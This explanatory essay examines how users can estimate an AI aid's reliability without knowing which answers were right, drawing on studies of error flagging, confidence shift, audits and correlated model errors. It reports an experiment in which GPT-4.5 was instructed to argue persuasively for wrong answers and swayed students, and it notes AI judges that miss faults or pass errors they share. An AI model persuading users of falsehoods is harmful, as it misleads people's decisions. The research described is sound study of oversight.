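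Users can flag the same share of answers from aids that differ greatly in reliability, even if they never raise a false alarm. Suppose a user has flagged 6% of an aid's answers, all of them wrong. The aid could be right 94% of the time, with the user catching every error. It could also be right 80% of the time with a user who catches 30% of its errors, or 40% of the time with a user who catches 10%. The user can't tell from the flags alone which of these is true, because a missed error looks like a right answer.

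### An example with measured rates

In Park and colleagues' experiment, people flagged 39.4% of explanations with a missing step and 15.5% of sound ones. The table shows what a user with those rates would see after 1,000 answers from aids of different accuracy.

| True accuracy | Answers flagged | Accuracy the user would estimate | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
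|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 167 | 83% | 12% | 4% |
| 80% | 203 | 80% | 39% | 15% |
| 50% | 275 | 73% | 72% | 42% |

These figures are only an illustration. Each person in the experiment judged a single explanation of a moral verdict, so nobody knows whether the same rates would hold for one person who judged 1,000 answers.

The user's estimate for the 80% aid is right by luck. They miss 121 of the 200 wrong answers, but they also flag 124 right answers as wrong, so the two errors nearly cancel out. They still have a poor idea of which answers to reject, because most of the ones they flag are right.

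Users would overrate a poor aid and underrate a very good one. An aid that was always wrong would seem to be right 61% of the time, and a perfect aid only 84.5% of the time. An aid that is wrong half of the time would therefore seem only about 11 points less accurate than one that is wrong one time in 20. Someone who would get 60% of the answers right alone should avoid the 50% aid, but would use it because it seems to be right 73% of the time. Someone who would get 90% right alone would refuse the 95% aid because it seems less accurate than they are.

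### Can the user correct the estimate?

A user who knew d and f could work backwards from the flags to the true error rate:

share of answers that are wrong = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two people who published it in 1978. Researchers now use it when one AI model marks another's answers and sometimes makes mistakes. For the 80% aid, it gives (0.203 − 0.155) / (0.394 − 0.155), which is 0.20, the true error rate.

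The result depends heavily on the user's estimate of f. If the same user thought they flagged 10% of right answers instead of 15.5%, they would calculate that the aid was wrong 35% of the time. If they thought they flagged 20%, they would calculate an error rate between 1% and 2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when d − f is small. Chance variation also matters more, so this user would need about 18 times as many answers as a perfect checker for an equally precise estimate.

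Measuring d and f requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how researchers can do this with a sample whose correct marks they know. A patient has no such sample of medical advice, and if they had one, they could test the aid directly.

A record with no flags may be the least informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored conversations between customers and automated agents. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no faults. A user who gets such a report can't put any limit on the true fault rate without independent data from people, because the judge may be unable to detect the faults that are there.

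### Learning without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice an aid's reliability when nobody tells them which answers were right. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

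In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Afterwards, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Assistant's first four answers | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback | Rated error, with feedback | Rated error, without feedback |
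|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Ratings of the best and worst assistants differed by 2.6 points with feedback but only 1 point without it. The formula predicts a reduced gap like this when people catch some errors but miss most. Without feedback, even the 1-point gap did not show in people's behaviour, as the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as the one that had been right four times.

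Students had some sense of whether the assistant was right in the first four conversations, which were about questions they had felt sure of. Without feedback, an assistant that was always right changed their minds in 83% of disagreements, and one that was always wrong did so in 53%. But on the fifth question, which they had felt very unsure about, they were just as easy to persuade of a false answer as a true one, so any doubts they had formed earlier did not protect them.

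Students had little reason to defend a fifth answer that was nearly a guess, and the two experiments took place at different times. Jones and colleagues addressed both problems in a third experiment by assigning feedback at random and choosing as the fifth question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% of students gave up the right answer on the assistant's advice if it had been reliable before, and 21% did if it had not. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

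Jones and colleagues found that students' trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected students to start out wary and become more trusting as the assistant proved itself. If this finding is typical, users who never learn of an aid's mistakes will keep trusting it about as much as they did at first. But five short conversations can't show what happens over months of use, and unlike most aids, this assistant had instructions to mislead.

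### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Some earlier experiments found that people could learn how good an adviser was without feedback. One way to do it is to notice how often the adviser agrees with you. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) gives the formula for questions with two options. If the user is right with probability u and the adviser with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

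ua + (1 − u)(1 − a).

If a user flags every answer that differs from their own, and is right a share u of the time alone, they will flag a share u of the adviser's wrong answers and 1 − u of its right ones. The difference, d − f, is therefore 2u − 1. It is 0.8 for a user who is right 90% of the time, for whom agreement is a good guide to the adviser's accuracy. It falls to 0.2 for a user who is right 60% of the time, and to 0 for one who is guessing, whose answers will match the adviser's half of the time however accurate the adviser is.

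Agreement is therefore most useful as a sign of reliability to people who hardly need the adviser. Jones and colleagues deliberately made agreement useless by choosing the early questions so that each student had answered exactly half of them correctly.

### Confidence that comes from the aid

People use their own confidence to decide when to ask for help and when to question an answer, and that confidence can come from the aid. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to say how sure they were. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its own prediction and confidence, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

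While people worked with the AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's. It was still closer to the AI's level in the last 40 predictions than in the first 40, although their accuracy had not changed. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. Li and colleagues could not detect this link while people worked with the AI or after the AI was gone.

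The shift made most participants' confidence less accurate. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident, but their confidence was still below the AI's, so moving towards it made them more overconfident. Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the effect. The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

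*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes two related findings. In one set of experiments with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another study, people who used an AI on law-school admission problems scored about three points higher than they would have been expected to without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points. In both cases, users would learn little about how far to trust the aid from how sure they felt.

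### Choosing an expert without being one

People faced this difficulty with human experts long before they had AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- The arguments that each expert gives.
- Whether other experts agree.
- Appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials.
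- Signs of interests or biases.
- The experts' past track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because they rest largely on claims the novice can't assess. Goldman suggests that a novice could still notice when one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, which may show that the first knows more. He warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, since well-coached witnesses give those too. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to nearly everything, so these qualities are even weaker evidence of its reliability.

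An aid's interests are often easier to find out about than its errors. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A user can ask what an aid's maker gains from its advice. But people are bad at telling honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Students who had learned that Jones and colleagues' assistant was always wrong thought it was about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them as that it was making mistakes.

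Users can still turn to track records, appraisals and agreement, which for an AI system means the results of its past advice, published test scores, expert audits and second opinions. These are all ways to judge the adviser rather than the advice itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but doubts that trying to judge the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified view either.

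### Waiting for results

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can assess the claim now, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can conclude that the astronomer knows something, without knowing how the astronomer makes the predictions.

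Jones and colleagues' students needed this feedback, and it did make them more discriminating. But Jones and colleagues point out that results outside the laboratory are rarely so prompt or clear. The effects of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons unrelated to the advice behind it. Historical, personal and political questions may never have a result that settles them.

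Judging advice by ambiguous results is like using an unreliable checker. Suppose good advice on a job application leads to an interview 30% of the time and bad advice 20% of the time. An applicant who treats every rejection as a sign of bad advice will flag 80% of the bad advice (d) and 70% of the good (f), so d − f is only 0.1. Over 20 applications, following an adviser who was always right would lead to about six interviews, and following one who was always wrong would lead to about four. Few people would notice that difference, and chance could easily reverse it.

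Goldman's cases also work because a lucky guess is unlikely. Nearly all the ways to try to land a spacecraft on the Moon fail, so a team that succeeds must know what it is doing. A lucky guess is much more likely with advice about an over-the-counter medicine. If ibuprofen would harm two out of 100 people who ask about it, an aid that told everyone to take it would have 98 good results. Its record would look excellent even though it had ignored everything people told it about their health. Goldman adds that a treatment should restore a patient or machine faster than no treatment would, but a single user with a headache can't tell how quickly it would have gone away without the medicine.

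### Test scores

A published test avoids the problem of missed errors, because whoever marks it has the right answers. But the score is an average, and the aid may be more or less reliable than that on the user's question.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it was not. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing how a model did on one question and predicting how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not always perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. The models studied, such as GPT-4, are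 now old, but a better average score does not by itself make a model perform as people expect.

The errors users notice may also mislead them about the errors they miss. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which mistakes on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than mistakes on hard ones. Users therefore have little reason to doubt an aid that has stopped making mistakes on easy tasks. If its remaining errors are mostly in answers that are hard to check, users will judge it mainly by the questions it answers best.

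A test can also describe a situation more fully than a user does. Suppose every question in a test of medical advice lists all the patient's medicines, and an aid answers 95% of the questions correctly. That score does not apply to a patient who forgets to mention a diuretic, unless the test also measured whether the aid asks about missing medicines.

### Random audits

An expert could instead check a random sample of the answers an aid has given to its users. If the aid were wrong 5% of the time, the chance that 60 random answers would all be right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if an expert checks 60 and finds no errors, users can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Finding one error would only rule out rates above about 8%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the expert would have to check about 300 answers without finding an error.

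These limits assume that the expert never misses an error. An expert who catches 80% of errors could only rule out error rates above about 6%. Someone who catches 39%, like the people who read explanations with a missing step, could only rule out rates above about 12%. It would help if auditors wrote down their own answer before seeing the aid's, since doctors in Xu and colleagues' experiment were worse at resisting an AI's wrong diagnosis if they saw it first. Auditors would also need to know about the patient's other medicines, or they could overlook the same thing as the aid.

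The sample sent to an expert has to include answers that seemed fine to the user. Sending only doubtful answers saves time, but it leaves out the errors the user didn't notice. With the 80% aid, an expert who checked only the 203 flagged answers would find 79 errors and miss the other 121.

Audits can also show how well users check. If an expert marks a random sample of answers that a user has already checked, comparing the two sets of marks gives estimates of d and f. This requires a larger sample, because 60 answers from an aid that is right 95% of the time would contain only about three errors.

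Time is the main obstacle for an individual. A pharmacist who needed five minutes per answer would take five hours to check 60 of them, which is too long for a patient who wants advice about one headache. A hospital, an insurer or a regulator could run one audit for thousands of patients. Each patient would then be relying on the auditor, much as they rely on a doctor's licence. The auditor would have to repeat the audit when the company changed the model, and the result would still be an average, with no guarantee for an unusual patient.

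### Asking the same model again

A second opinion from an AI model takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Whether it is worth anything depends on a condition that Goldman states for human experts. Suppose expert X has endorsed a claim, and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X endorses the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X endorses the claim and it is false).

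Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They are certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. The agreement of a thousand followers therefore adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Asking a model to check again may not reveal the errors it missed the first time. Park and colleagues had a model look for errors in the same explanations five separate times. It identified the contradictions every time, but found omissions in only 28.4% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the five together would have found about 81% of the omissions. They found only 42%, because the model kept missing the same ones.

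Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this pattern in answers to trivia and science questions. They asked a model each question 16 times and called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

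Many methods for catching a model's errors look for disagreement between its attempts. Tan and colleagues measured how often one such method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, which guessing would do half the time. It succeeded in 82% to 92% of comparisons when errors varied between attempts, but only 36% to 54% when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Repeating a question can therefore expose errors that vary but not those that stay the same, which may make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

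### Asking a different model

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B, a model from another company, consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They also detected more of a model's self-consistent errors when they added signals from inside a second model, and a larger model from a different family seemed to help most. Ordinary users can't see those signals, but they can compare different models' answers.

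In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models on another set of about 12,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

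The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions with no list of options, and counted an error as shared only if the other model repeated it in every attempt. Kim, Garg and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers, and left out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. Advice has no list of options either, but two models may still share an error because they learned the same popular misconception.

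Comparing two models' answers exposes fewer errors when the models share mistakes. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, B would repeat only about 7% of A's wrong answers, so comparing the two would expose 93% of A's errors. Now suppose B also misses half of the 20 questions A misses, and picks the same wrong option as A on 60% of those. The two models are then both right on 70 questions, give the same wrong answer on 6 and disagree on 24. Comparing them exposes only 70% of A's errors, and when they agree, they are wrong about 8% of the time instead of 2%. Apart from the 60%, these numbers are invented.

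*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also reflects how often models fail together. It is the percentage of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer. In the example, that is 6 out of 30, or 20%.

Even with these shared errors, the comparison would do much better than people did with omissions. B would disagree with 70% of A's wrong answers and 12.5% of its right ones, so d − f would be 0.575, compared with 0.239 for the people in Park and colleagues' experiment. When A and B disagree, the user still has to choose between them.

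Using one model to mark another's answers can also distort the test scores that users see. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked errors it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

### When the checker couldn't have solved it either

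A second model might also judge an answer without producing one of its own. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a model is worse at judging answers whose faults it could not have fixed itself. They planted faults in a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. A small model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment about the fault and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the fault, so they knew which revision was better.

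A larger model had to choose between those revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for faults it had been able to fix without a comment, and 72.2% of the time for faults it had needed a comment to fix. The link between solving and checking therefore seems to hold for models too.

The gap has other possible explanations. Some faults may have been subtler and so harder for any judge to see. The AI model that decided whether each revision had fixed its fault may also have made mistakes, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on the planted faults. Even at 72.2%, a judge would be of some use to a patient who had no better way to choose between two pieces of advice, provided the patient did not treat its verdict as final.

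The comments raised the share of planted faults that the larger model fixed from 86% to 96%, and the share that the small model fixed from 43% to 78%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found similar gains with comments that real users had made to chatbots, though it was harder to tell in those conversations whether a revision had solved the problem. Users sometimes know something about their own situation that no model does. A patient who doesn't mention the diuretic may ask three models about the headache and get three answers that leave it out.
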